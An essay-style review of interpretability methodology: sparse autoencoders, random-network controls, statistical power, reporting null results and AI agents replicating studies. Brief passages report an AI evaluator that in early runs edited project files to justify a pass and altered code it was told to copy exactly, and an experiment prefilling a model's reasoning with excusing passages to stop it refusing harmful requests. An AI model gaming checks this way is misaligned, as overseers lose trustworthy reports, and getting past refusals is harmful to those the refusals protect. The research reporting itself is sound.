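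Reading the model's reasoning was enough in the shutdown experiment, but Lindsey's reasons suggest that it may not always be. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, reading a model's reasoning will reveal less, and researchers will need tools that read activations. Anthropic's team has also spent more time investigating real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computers.

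The team's publications fit its description of the shift. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method was immediately used in an audit. In October 2026, the only new post in Anthropic's series of informal updates was about the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The lens averages, over many positions in text, how small changes in a layer's activations affect later computation. An improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. It also uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind some of the saliency maps that did poorly under randomisation. One month's post is weak evidence of how much SAE work continues inside the company.

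The available signs do not suggest that people outside the laboratories stopped using SAEs. McDougall and colleagues justified their 2025 release by citing a "surge" of work that used SAEs to study models and trace circuits, and Nanda and colleagues remarked that using SAEs to uncover hidden objectives was not a neglected topic. These are impressions from one team, which had released SAEs of its own. They also concern uses of SAEs, whereas DeepMind cut back work on the method itself. Showing whether either kind of work shrank would require separate counts of papers and grants for each, from before and after March 2025.

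The ambitious position also gained new supporters, some of whom see no need for SAEs. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. Early research on circuits relied on InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. According to Cammarata, ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without changing the training data or model size.

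If that holds for language models, the main reason for training SAEs disappears. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they will be active. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' results on neuron circuits. Some neurons still have more than one meaning. For example, a "Colorado" neuron has a rare "Tornado" mode that a description based on typical examples could miss.

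The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. The talks are evidence of commercial interest, but other researchers still have to test whether the neurons are as easy to read as Goodfire reports.

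## Which lessons has the field failed to absorb?

Some critics say that interpretability keeps repeating its mistakes. A method becomes popular because its output looks sensible, and later someone finds that the output looks just as sensible for a network that has learned nothing. The history of comparing trained networks with random ones largely supports this criticism. But other habits have improved, and at least one easily quoted statistic about the field's carelessness measures something narrower than it seems to.

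### One check, method after method

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised image classifiers to test saliency maps. That year, according to the literature review in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Conneau and colleagues found that probes could recover information from random sentence representations. By 2025, researchers had extended randomisation checks to newer methods. Heap and colleagues applied them to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Méloux and colleagues found circuits in random toy networks. Sutter and colleagues proved that causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm, can also produce explanations for random networks. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAEs themselves.

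Specialists knew the lesson and kept applying it, but mostly to test methods that others already used. Seven years after the saliency study, Heap and colleagues still had to recommend that researchers routinely use random baselines. In 2026, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* gave missing random-model checks as an example of a pitfall, citing the 2018 study.

### The salmon and the random network

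The dead salmon study of 2009 illustrated the problem of multiple comparisons. A brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the standard analysis tested each cube separately for a response to the photographs. If there are 50,000 cubes and noise passes the test once in 1,000 times, about 50 cubes will seem to respond, even in a dead fish. The remedy is to make the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows.

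*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this error with a copy of BERT whose weights are random. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, found the main directions of variation in each layer, and tested whether each direction correlated with sentiment. Several correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.

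That correction does nothing for the sentiment probes described earlier, which really did beat guessing even on random copies of BERT. For such cases, the proposed remedy is to run the same method on many random copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If 30 match it, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the result is weak evidence about what the network learned.

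Sentiment failed this test at every layer, but two other findings partly passed. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in BERT's middle layers, and by much less than they beat a simple guess. The third experiment repeated a well-known result, that a probe can predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In Pythia 160M, the vectors for the place names explained about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them, and still explained about 38% after passing through randomised layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, so training had added some geographic information. A researcher who compared those layers only with guessing would have credited them with much of the information that was already in the input vectors.

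The last two experiments also show why the kind of randomness matters. For geography, the random copies kept the trained word vectors, so the test measured what the later layers added. Randomising the word vectors too would have measured what training as a whole added. Neither test would show that the model uses the information.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. A pollster who interviews 1,000 voters reports a margin of error because another 1,000 would have given a slightly different result. Similarly, a circuit found with one set of prompts is an estimate, because another set might have produced a different circuit.

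To define what they are estimating, researchers must choose which questions about the network the explanation should answer (such as what the output would be if a certain neuron were off), what form the explanation may take (such as a circuit or a linear probe), and how to score wrong answers. The best explanation is the one of that form with the lowest average error over those questions. If several tie, researchers should report all of them or ask further questions that separate them.

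This proposal covers cases that the random-network test would miss. In the small network where parts A and B each copy the input, a circuit containing only A would probably beat a random network easily, even though it leaves out half the mechanism. The proposal has less evidence behind it than the test does. Its experiments cover only probes, and the claim that most failures have the same cause, evidence that fits several explanations equally well, rests on argument rather than measurement. The framework is also meant for testing hypotheses, not for the exploratory work that produces them.

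The compute required is a poor excuse for skipping the test on probes. Twenty random copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, and some controls need at most one extra run of the network. It is a better excuse for SAEs, because a researcher would have to train a new SAE for each random copy.

### What users in other sciences do

Many users of interpretability methods work in other sciences. Geneticists, for example, train networks to predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA, then want to know which letters of the DNA mattered. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, surveyed such work in 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025. They found that 86% used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on looking at the method's output and judging whether it made sense, and 2.81%, or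 about 100 papers, checked the output with a laboratory experiment. Most papers presented one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology, and they typically did not say whether other cases had been examined or whether any had failed.

Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash extracted these data and then checked its own answers against each paper. One of the researchers checked the answers for 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98% of them overall, and with 99% of those about whether a paper reported a failure. The 99% is easy to reach if papers rarely report failures, because a model that always answered "no" would nearly always be right. The study's percentages also cover every paper the search returned. One search term was "attention mechanism", which an abstract can mention even if the paper doesn't explain any model, so the share of real interpretability studies with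 laboratory checks may be somewhat higher than 2.81%.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether these habits do harm by applying five methods to three genomic models and five DNA-binding proteins. The methods often disagreed about which letters mattered. The highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.37, and one pair had a correlation of about zero. Some pairs agreed more on the 20 most important positions. The closest pair had an overlap score of 0.494, or roughly 13 shared positions out of 20.

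Zhou and colleagues also compared the explanations with binding sites located by experiments. The protein CTCF binds to a long, distinctive pattern, and in one of the models each method's highest-scoring region typically covered more than half of the true site. For the proteins SP1 and TBP, the highest-scoring regions usually missed the site almost completely. A geneticist who published three accurate maps for CTCF could therefore badly mislead readers about how the method performs on other proteins.

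The methods may have described the model accurately despite the misses. SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and a network might predict binding from that composition without finding the site. A faithful map would then miss the site too. Masking the letters that each method ranked highest barely changed the predictions for SP1 and TBP, as one would expect if the network relied on a cue spread over the whole sequence. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that none of the methods had reliably found what drove the predictions. Either way, a biologist who treated the highlighted region as the binding site would be wrong.

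This is also common outside genomics. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) reviewed 187 papers from various fields that applied AI to a practical problem and called the model explainable. The review selected papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input. In 152 of the papers (81%), the researchers had not evaluated the explanation method, although the review counted even a case study as an evaluation.

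### Does anyone test explanations on people?

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.7% of explainable AI papers tested an explanation with people. The team searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers with explainability keywords in the title or abstract. Only 253 of them also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had run such a test. The 0.7% is 128 divided by 18,254.

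That calculation assumes that none of the other 18,001 papers included a human test, but nobody read them to check. The search also required "human" or "user" to come just before one of a short list of words, such as "experiment", "trial" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would have counted as having no human test. The true share is therefore at least 0.7%, and may be much higher.

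In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) got a much higher figure by having a language model answer questions about the papers themselves. They covered 617 explainability and interpretability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences.

| Papers counted | Share with a human study |
|---|---|
| All 18,254 papers matching the explainability keywords | 0.7% |
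| The 237 relevant papers that also mentioned human evaluation | 54% |
| 617 conference papers, according to their own claims | 11% |

Suh and colleagues argued that even a tenfold error would bring their figure only to 7%. The figure for the conference papers is higher, at 11%, but they are a different population, and 11% is still low for a field that often promises to help people understand models. The number of studies also doesn't reflect their quality. Of the 128 papers with a human test, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

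A paper that claims its explanations will help doctors or loan applicants needs a test with human participants. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, and a researcher who claims only to have found a circuit has no reason to run such a test.

### Why would the same mistakes recur?

One common answer is that interpretability lacks a shared measure of success. Someone who proposes a new image classifier has to show that it labels more images correctly, but nobody has a list of correct explanations against which to test an interpretability method. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field has no clear signal of success and no agreed standards. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that deep learning could advance for years without much theory because its results visibly improved, while explainability has no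 such measure to guide it.

This helps explain why researchers found it hard to choose between methods, but not why they skipped the random-network check, which they could have run without a correct explanation for comparison.

Orgad and colleagues also blame incentives. They argue that a paper can be accepted for proposing a new method without showing that anyone can use it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. The conference survey is consistent with their argument, since 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. But it did not compare accepted papers with rejected ones, or interpretability with the rest of machine learning, where Orgad and colleagues say the same incentives exist.

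Their own figures come from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, meaning research that leads to decisions outside the field. For 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer flagged the work as not actionable enough. This shows the problem is common even among people who chose a workshop on the subject. The figure doesn't measure whether reviewers elsewhere reward novelty over careful testing, so the argument about incentives remains informed opinion. The related suspicion that striking pictures help papers get accepted is also plausible, given how often researchers have judged saliency maps by eye, but these surveys did not test it.

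There is better evidence about how users choose their tools. Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned 34 people, most of them academics, who had used explanation methods in a project. When asked why they had picked a method, 18 mentioned ease of use or good documentation, 16 popularity, and 10 rigorous research behind it. Eight had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. SHAP and LIME both come with convenient software, and by May 2023 the papers introducing them had more than 12,000 citations each. A user who installs such a package can easily miss a critique published at a machine-learning conference.

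But reading the critique may not be enough to change practice. In Suh and colleagues' sample, 11 papers cited an earlier work by Miller and colleagues that had criticised the field for not testing explanations with people. Six of the 11 included a human test, almost the same proportion as in the whole sample. Eleven papers are too few to settle the matter, but the result supports the view of Moshkovitz and colleagues that researchers mostly know about the problem, and that earlier appeals failed because the field's goals, tests and uses do not fit together.

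Another explanation is that the field keeps poor records. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* notes that useful criticism often appears in forum posts, social media threads and chat servers, where it is hard to find and may disappear. This claim is based on the observations of people who work in the field rather than on a count, but the unpublished work at Redwood is one example of what can be lost.

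Published results can also lose detail as others repeat them. Hendrycks and Hiscott give an overly broad account of the 2018 randomisation test, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as loosely as Sarpong and Commey do. In both cases people remembered that something had failed but not exactly what. A researcher who relies on such a summary may discard a method that works, or assume that a newer method is safe because the old failure had a different name.

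### What has improved

The conference survey also contains the best evidence against the charge. In 56% of the papers, researchers claimed to have tested faithfulness, and in 74% they claimed to have compared their work with existing methods. The survey did not assess how good the tests were. The answers from its language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched a human reader's in 22 of 25 sampled cases.

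The survey shows no clear trend over the short period it covers. The share claiming faithfulness tests rose from 49% to 52% at NeurIPS between 2023 and 2024. It fell from 58% to 53% at ICML over the same years, and from 63% to 61% at ICLR between 2024 and 2025. None of the survey's 20 questions covered random networks, so it cannot show whether that check has become more common since 2018.

Changes in method are easier to see. Researchers who once might have stopped at a probe or a heatmap now often intervene on the network to see what changes. Causal tests have their own problems, such as dormant pathways and components that compensate for each other, but these are different from the mistake of inferring causation from correlation. Shi and colleagues (2024) developed formal hypothesis tests for circuits, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats as the closest precursor to its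 own proposal.

Shared benchmarks have begun to provide the missing score. Orgad and colleagues point to AxBench, which compares SAEs with prompting and fine-tuning, and to MIB, a 2025 benchmark that compares methods for locating circuits and causal variables. AxBench quickly revealed a weakness that comparing SAEs only with each other would have missed, and the researchers who later improved SAE steering used it to measure their progress. Some users outside the field, such as the team that built the Bangla sign-language classifier, have also used random controls, and 13 of the 34 practitioners said they had used some kind of sanity check.

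Interpretability research still often falls short on basic statistics. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used an AI system to run and assess the code behind interpretability research. Code repositories written by people passed its check for statistical significance 60% of the time, while projects in which AI research agents had pursued open-ended questions never passed. If agents take over more interpretability research, their instructions will have to ask for statistical checks, because the agents did not include them unprompted.

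## How should a negative finding be reported?

When an interpretability method fails a test, the fault may lie with the method, its implementation, the task, or the hypothesis that a good method should succeed at that task. The failure alone does not show which. For example, after Google DeepMind's SAE probes performed worse than a linear probe, Marks blamed the hypothesis about generalisation rather than the SAEs. A useful report helps readers rule out as many of these explanations as possible.

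### Ruling out the other explanations

The claim under test has to be specific enough to be wrong. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) recounts security researcher Nicholas Carlini's complaint that the designers of InstaHide, a method for protecting training data, called it private without defining the word, so no attack could count as breaking it. Claiming that a latent "represents deception" creates the same problem unless one specifies which texts should activate it or what should change when it is ablated.

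Researchers should also commit to a prediction in advance, so that they cannot choose an interpretation to suit the result. *HiPACE* (2026) tested whether a threshold based on a theorem could predict how much feature absorption an SAE would show for 50 families of related words. The team had registered a prediction of a negative correlation, but the correlation was +0.41, higher than 99.6% of the values from shuffled data. The team had used the number of words in each family as a stand-in for the number of features active at once, and family size turned out to drive the result. The stand-in may therefore explain the failed prediction, so the result does not refute the theorem.

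Readers need to know when a project's plans changed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that real latents outscored matched controls by 0.39 in the first run of an SAE experiment, and discloses that the team made every later change to the procedure after it knew that result. Readers also need to know how many other ideas the researchers tried. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) lists all 141 hypotheses its project tested. About 70 were clearly negative and 30 inconclusive, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest control. If all 141 had been false, about seven would still have passed a 5% significance test by chance.

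A positive control is a case in which the method ought to succeed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a measurement that failed one. It was meant to test whether the direction for refusing a request lies within a three-dimensional space of moral directions in a chat model. The score was the share of a direction's length that falls inside that space, so a low score would suggest that refusal and morality are separate. But directions already known to be moral scored only 0.40 to 0.47 when left out of the set that defined the space. At that point in the text, the activations vary in effectively 14.7 dimensions, and a random direction in 14.7 dimensions has about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of its length in any three of them. Because the measurement could not distinguish a moral direction from a random one, a low score for refusal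 would not have been evidence that refusal and morality are separate.

A positive control can also show that a method works when it seems broken. When Reblitz-Richardson patched activations in Llama 3.1, the model's tendency to refuse changed erratically, rising for some requests and falling for others. The same patch shifted the model's moral judgements consistently, so the patch worked. The model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests before patching, which left little room for change. These examples come from one research programme and four models, but other researchers can run similar checks with little extra work.

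The baseline needs as much tuning as the method. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a new training algorithm that appeared to beat a standard one only because its designers had tuned the standard one badly. In negative findings, the danger is usually that researchers who expect a method to fail may stop adjusting it too soon, so they should report what they tried to make it work. SAE-based unlearning, for example, seemed to perform poorly until Muhamed and colleagues changed when they applied the SAE intervention. Such attempts should use data separate from the test data, because with enough tries on the test data, one will eventually succeed by chance.

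The conclusion should cover only the models and conditions that the evidence supports. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. The heads tended to appear after about 2 billion tokens of training in every model, but their positions in the network varied much more. Someone who looked for such a head at the same position in a second model could wrongly report that the model had none. Trott therefore separates claims about a component's function from claims about its position, its development during training, its relations to other components and its geometry. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

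Finally, other people need the code and data to check the implementation. The data should include the result of every trial, so that others can recalculate the statistics or combine the results with their own.

### What can zero successes exclude?

Suppose a method succeeds with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it fails on all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, we set this probability to 5%:

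(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate.

| Trials, all failures | Bound from 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43% | 35% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Twenty failures rule out very little. A method that works 10% of the time would still fail all 20 trials in 12% of experiments. A thousand failures rule out a success rate above 0.3%, but only if the trials are independent. If a model answers 20 questions 50 times each and nearly always repeats itself, the experiment is closer to 20 trials than to 1,000.

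The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Reblitz-Richardson tried to stop the open model GPT-OSS-20B from refusing harmful requests by starting its reasoning with a passage that excused the request. This failed on all seven requests. In a later test with passages of increasing strength, the strongest worked on 6 of 10 requests, and on 5 of 10 when repeated. The first passage probably failed because it was too weak rather than because of bad luck, since a method with a 60% success rate would fail seven times in a row only about once in 600 attempts.

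Many experiments compare two success rates instead. The smallest effect that such an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. With 100 prompts per group and success rates near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.071, so the smallest detectable difference is about 20 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take 100 times as many prompts. (Jacopin's rhyme study, with 1,260 cases, could detect a rate of about 1.4%.)

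*Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail without warning, reports null results from five comparisons with 114 pairs each. The differences were at most 2.63 points, but the design could reliably detect only differences of 17 to 19 points or more. The study rightly warns against concluding that the conditions were equivalent. However, the 95% confidence interval for one comparison ran from −2.63 to 7.89 points, which rules out far more than the 19-point figure suggests. The estimate of detectable differences was apparently based on more variation than the data contained. Researchers should report the confidence interval alongside that estimate, because the interval shows which effects the results rule out.

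The smallest difference a study can detect depends on what it counts as a trial. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) compared ways of training a deepfake detector, with three training runs for each. It could detect a difference of about 0.9 AUROC points when it counted videos as trials, but only 1.5 or more when it counted training runs. The second figure is safer for a claim about training methods, because scoring thousands of videos with the same network reveals little about how another training run would turn out.

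Working positive controls are no substitute for calculating whether a study has enough data to detect a plausible effect. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion in audio that included physiological recordings, found no effect in individual participants, although its positive controls worked. The researchers calculated only afterwards that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. They warn that a negative result of this kind can be uninformative.

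It is better to calculate whether an experiment can settle a question before running it. Reblitz-Richardson used saved results to check whether a larger run on Llama could settle an unclear comparison, and found that no practical sample size would. The outcome was already near its maximum, so the experiment needed a different measurement rather than more data.

### One null result, reported twice

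Suppose an earlier paper gave a recipe for finding a direction that makes a chat model admit ignorance instead of inventing facts about people who do not exist. A second team tries it on another model. A bad report of this invented experiment might read:

> We steered a second model with the "admits ignorance" direction. This worked on 0 of 20 questions, although prompting did work. Steering is not a reliable way to stop models from making things up.

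Readers cannot tell whether the code worked, how strong the steering was, or how hard the team tried. The data are compatible with a success rate of 14%, but the conclusion covers every kind of steering in every model. A good report of a larger version of the experiment would contain the following.

| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The published recipe finds a direction that makes a model admit ignorance about invented people. The original paper reported success on 33% of questions with Model A. |
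| Prediction | Before testing, we registered a prediction of at least 10% on Model B. |
| Result | Steering worked on 0 of 1,000 new questions. |
| Positive controls | On Model A, our code worked on 312 of 1,000 questions. On Model B, the same code with a direction for French produced French answers to 940 of 1,000. |
| Baseline | A prompt asking Model B to admit ignorance worked on 410 of 1,000 questions. We chose it from 40 wordings, using 200 separate questions. |
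| Rescue attempts | We chose the layer and strength from 40 combinations, using the same 200 questions. We also trained a direction on 2,000 examples. It worked on 3 of 1,000 questions. |
| Smallest detectable rate | If the recipe worked on 0.3% of such questions, we would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. |
| Scope | This applies to Model B, to English questions about invented people, and to directions found in these two ways. |
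| Materials | We have released the code, the registered plan, all the questions and every answer. |

The result on Model A makes a coding error unlikely, and the French answers show that the team could steer Model B. The prompt shows that Model B can admit ignorance, so the task was possible. The best remaining explanation is that the recipe does not find a usable direction in Model B. Someone may still find one with another method, and they will know which 40 combinations the team tried.

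### A checklist for explainability papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a more general checklist for papers that offer explanations of AI models. It has five questions:

1. Does the paper define precisely what it is trying to explain, and for whom?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that matches its goal, instead of treating a picture as proof?
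4. Does it describe a concrete use, beyond vague promises such as "helps trust"?
5. Does it evaluate the explanation with people in the intended setting, or at least with a measure validated for that task?

They concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five, though earlier work has met each one separately. Papers often miss the first. Only 11% of the 617 conference papers they surveyed claimed to formally define explainability or interpretability.

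The checklist would make failures easier to recognise, because others can test a paper that has a precise goal and a refutable claim. It doesn't require a positive control or a statement of the smallest detectable effect, so a weak null result could pass it. The last two questions also suit tools for users better than research on how networks work, which Moshkovitz and colleagues largely exempt from their criticism.

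### Where can researchers publish one?

The quickest option is an informal post, such as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* or the DeepMind team's progress updates, but nobody has to review it. Schaeffer and colleagues add that arguments on social media may be decided by who has more followers. One researcher who discovered the badly tuned baseline mentioned above reported it only on Twitter, because he thought the field would not value a paper on it.

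Preregistration works with any of these formats. A team can publish its plan before the experiment, as *HiPACE* did, and then report the result in a post or a paper. This fixes the prediction in advance but does not guarantee that anyone will publish a failure.

Some venues invite negative results. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP met for the seventh time in October 2026, alongside the language-technology conference EMNLP. ICBINB ("I Can't Believe It's Not Better") met at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April. NeurIPS has made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of its December 6 to 13 meeting, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. ECIR, a conference in the neighbouring field of information retrieval, also has a *Call for Reproducibility Papers*.

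| Venue in 2026 | What it accepts | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Insights workshop | Reasonable ideas that failed, simple baselines that do suspiciously well, unstable results, faulty metrics | Up to 4 pages, or a 1–2 page abstract of work published elsewhere |
| ICBINB | Failures and limitations of large language models | Up to 4 pages on the problem, the proposed solution, the outcome and the reason for failure |
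| NeurIPS reproducibility track | Confirmations, partial replications and failures to reproduce | Acceptance by the journal TMLR first; the original claim must date from 2025 or later |
| ECIR reproducibility track | Repeated experiments, successful or not | A different team from the original one |

ICBINB asks researchers to investigate why the method failed and, ideally, to find the answer. This makes papers more useful, but it may also tempt researchers to guess when their evidence fits several explanations. In an earlier call, the same initiative preferred an explanation but didn't require one, and the 2026 workshop still allowed two-page papers to leave it out. The Insights workshop instead invited those who reported a failure to nominate the original positive study for a joint discussion, where the researchers behind it might spot a mistake in the implementation.

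The NeurIPS track brings the most prestige. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* traces it to a small community experiment in 2018 and states that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. But the track considers only claims published in leading conferences and journals since 2025. A new test of the 2022 IOI circuit would not qualify, nor would a test of a finding that a company published only on its own website.

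Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to go further and create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. The track would also take papers that accept a published experiment but dispute its assumptions or conclusions, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with attention weights. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, substantive, constructive and significant. The original researchers could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it criticised. These links might help, since one published critique that Schaeffer and colleagues mention has only 2% as many citations as its target. They admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal. NeurIPS published the proposal in 2025 and has a new reproducibility track that partly overlaps with the proposed one.

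### Replication by AI agents

Rerunning a study takes a person hours or days, so few reviewers do it. *The Story is Not the Science* presents MechEvalAgent, an AI system that uses Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to run a project's code, read its report, and test whether the findings extend to new data or models. The researchers tried it on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents had produced twenty of them, ten by trying to replicate known results and ten by pursuing open-ended questions, and people had written the other ten. Three of the researchers also assessed the projects using the same checklists, with one person per project.

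MechEvalAgent agreed with the human assessors on more than 80% of the judgements. It found 67 of the 87 problems they had found and reported 51 others. It usually took less than 30 minutes on a project by AI agents and about an hour on one by people, while the human assessors took 2.2 hours per project on average. Agreement fell to about 45% when MechEvalAgent could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report.

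Some of the problems were serious. In one project, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying it used only the first 20 examples; the full data gave 0.72. In another, an agent claimed that its results "strongly" supported a circuit that recovered −4.2% of the model's performance. A repository written by people lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

The 51 extra problems are harder to interpret. MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times and counted a problem if any assessment returned a "fail", which catches more real faults but also raises more false alarms. Many disagreements with the human assessors concerned repetitive code, which doesn't affect a scientific conclusion. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility fault, but these faults included errors that the original agent had fixed a few steps later. In early runs, MechEvalAgent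 also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and it sometimes changed code that it was instructed to copy exactly.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, set AI agents a harder task. They gave three systems the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and each had to design and run its own test. The systems were Claude Code, AI Scientist (an earlier system), and Mechanist, which has a library of 32 interpretability methods. Three human experts and two AI judges scored the attempts. The experts gave Mechanist 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores were about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's and 31% to 38% higher than AI Scientist's. The AI judges also ranked Mechanist first, but by smaller margins.

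The scores measure how well each system carried out its tests, not how many of the 16 claims held up. The systems' errors show why a failed replication by an agent is weak evidence on its own. Claude Code replaced one steering method with another, and used a fixed steering strength where Mechanist had tuned it on separate data. AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing software and misplaced files, and finished with only a minimal experiment. If any of these attempts had found no effect, the agent's mistakes could easily have been the reason. An agent's report therefore needs a positive control at least as much as a person's does, and it should list every substitution the agent made.

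### Do weak null results do harm?

One objection to publishing more negative findings is that many will come from small or careless experiments and add noise. How much a null result should change anyone's mind depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working, and a useless method passes the test 5% of the time. If the power is only 20%, a null result should lower the 50% to 46%:

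(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.46

If the power is 95%, the same calculation gives 5%. Readers who know the power can almost ignore the first result, so most of the harm comes from reports that omit the power.

Small studies can also be worth combining. If ten teams each find 0 successes in 20 comparable trials, together they have 0 in 200, and the upper bound on the success rate falls from about 15% to 1.5%. Reblitz-Richardson added 19 pairs of prompts to an original 23. The new pairs were inconclusive by themselves, but combining them with the originals narrowed the main uncertainty interval by about a third. Nobody could combine small studies this way if journals and workshops accepted only decisive failures, because the inconclusive ones would go unpublished.

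The more serious objection is that publishing an early failure may discourage the people who would have made the method work. New methods often work badly until someone finds the right settings. Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe critics who reported that a defence against adversarial attacks was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise the claim. Inviting the original researchers to comment before publication would catch some of these errors.

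Researchers can reduce the remaining risk by reporting the finding separately from the decision they base on it. A team with a limited budget may reasonably drop a method on evidence too weak to refute it. DeepMind's team did this openly when it gave SAE research a lower priority "for the moment" and described what might make it a priority again. Another team with more time, or a better idea for training SAEs, could reasonably continue after reading the same results.
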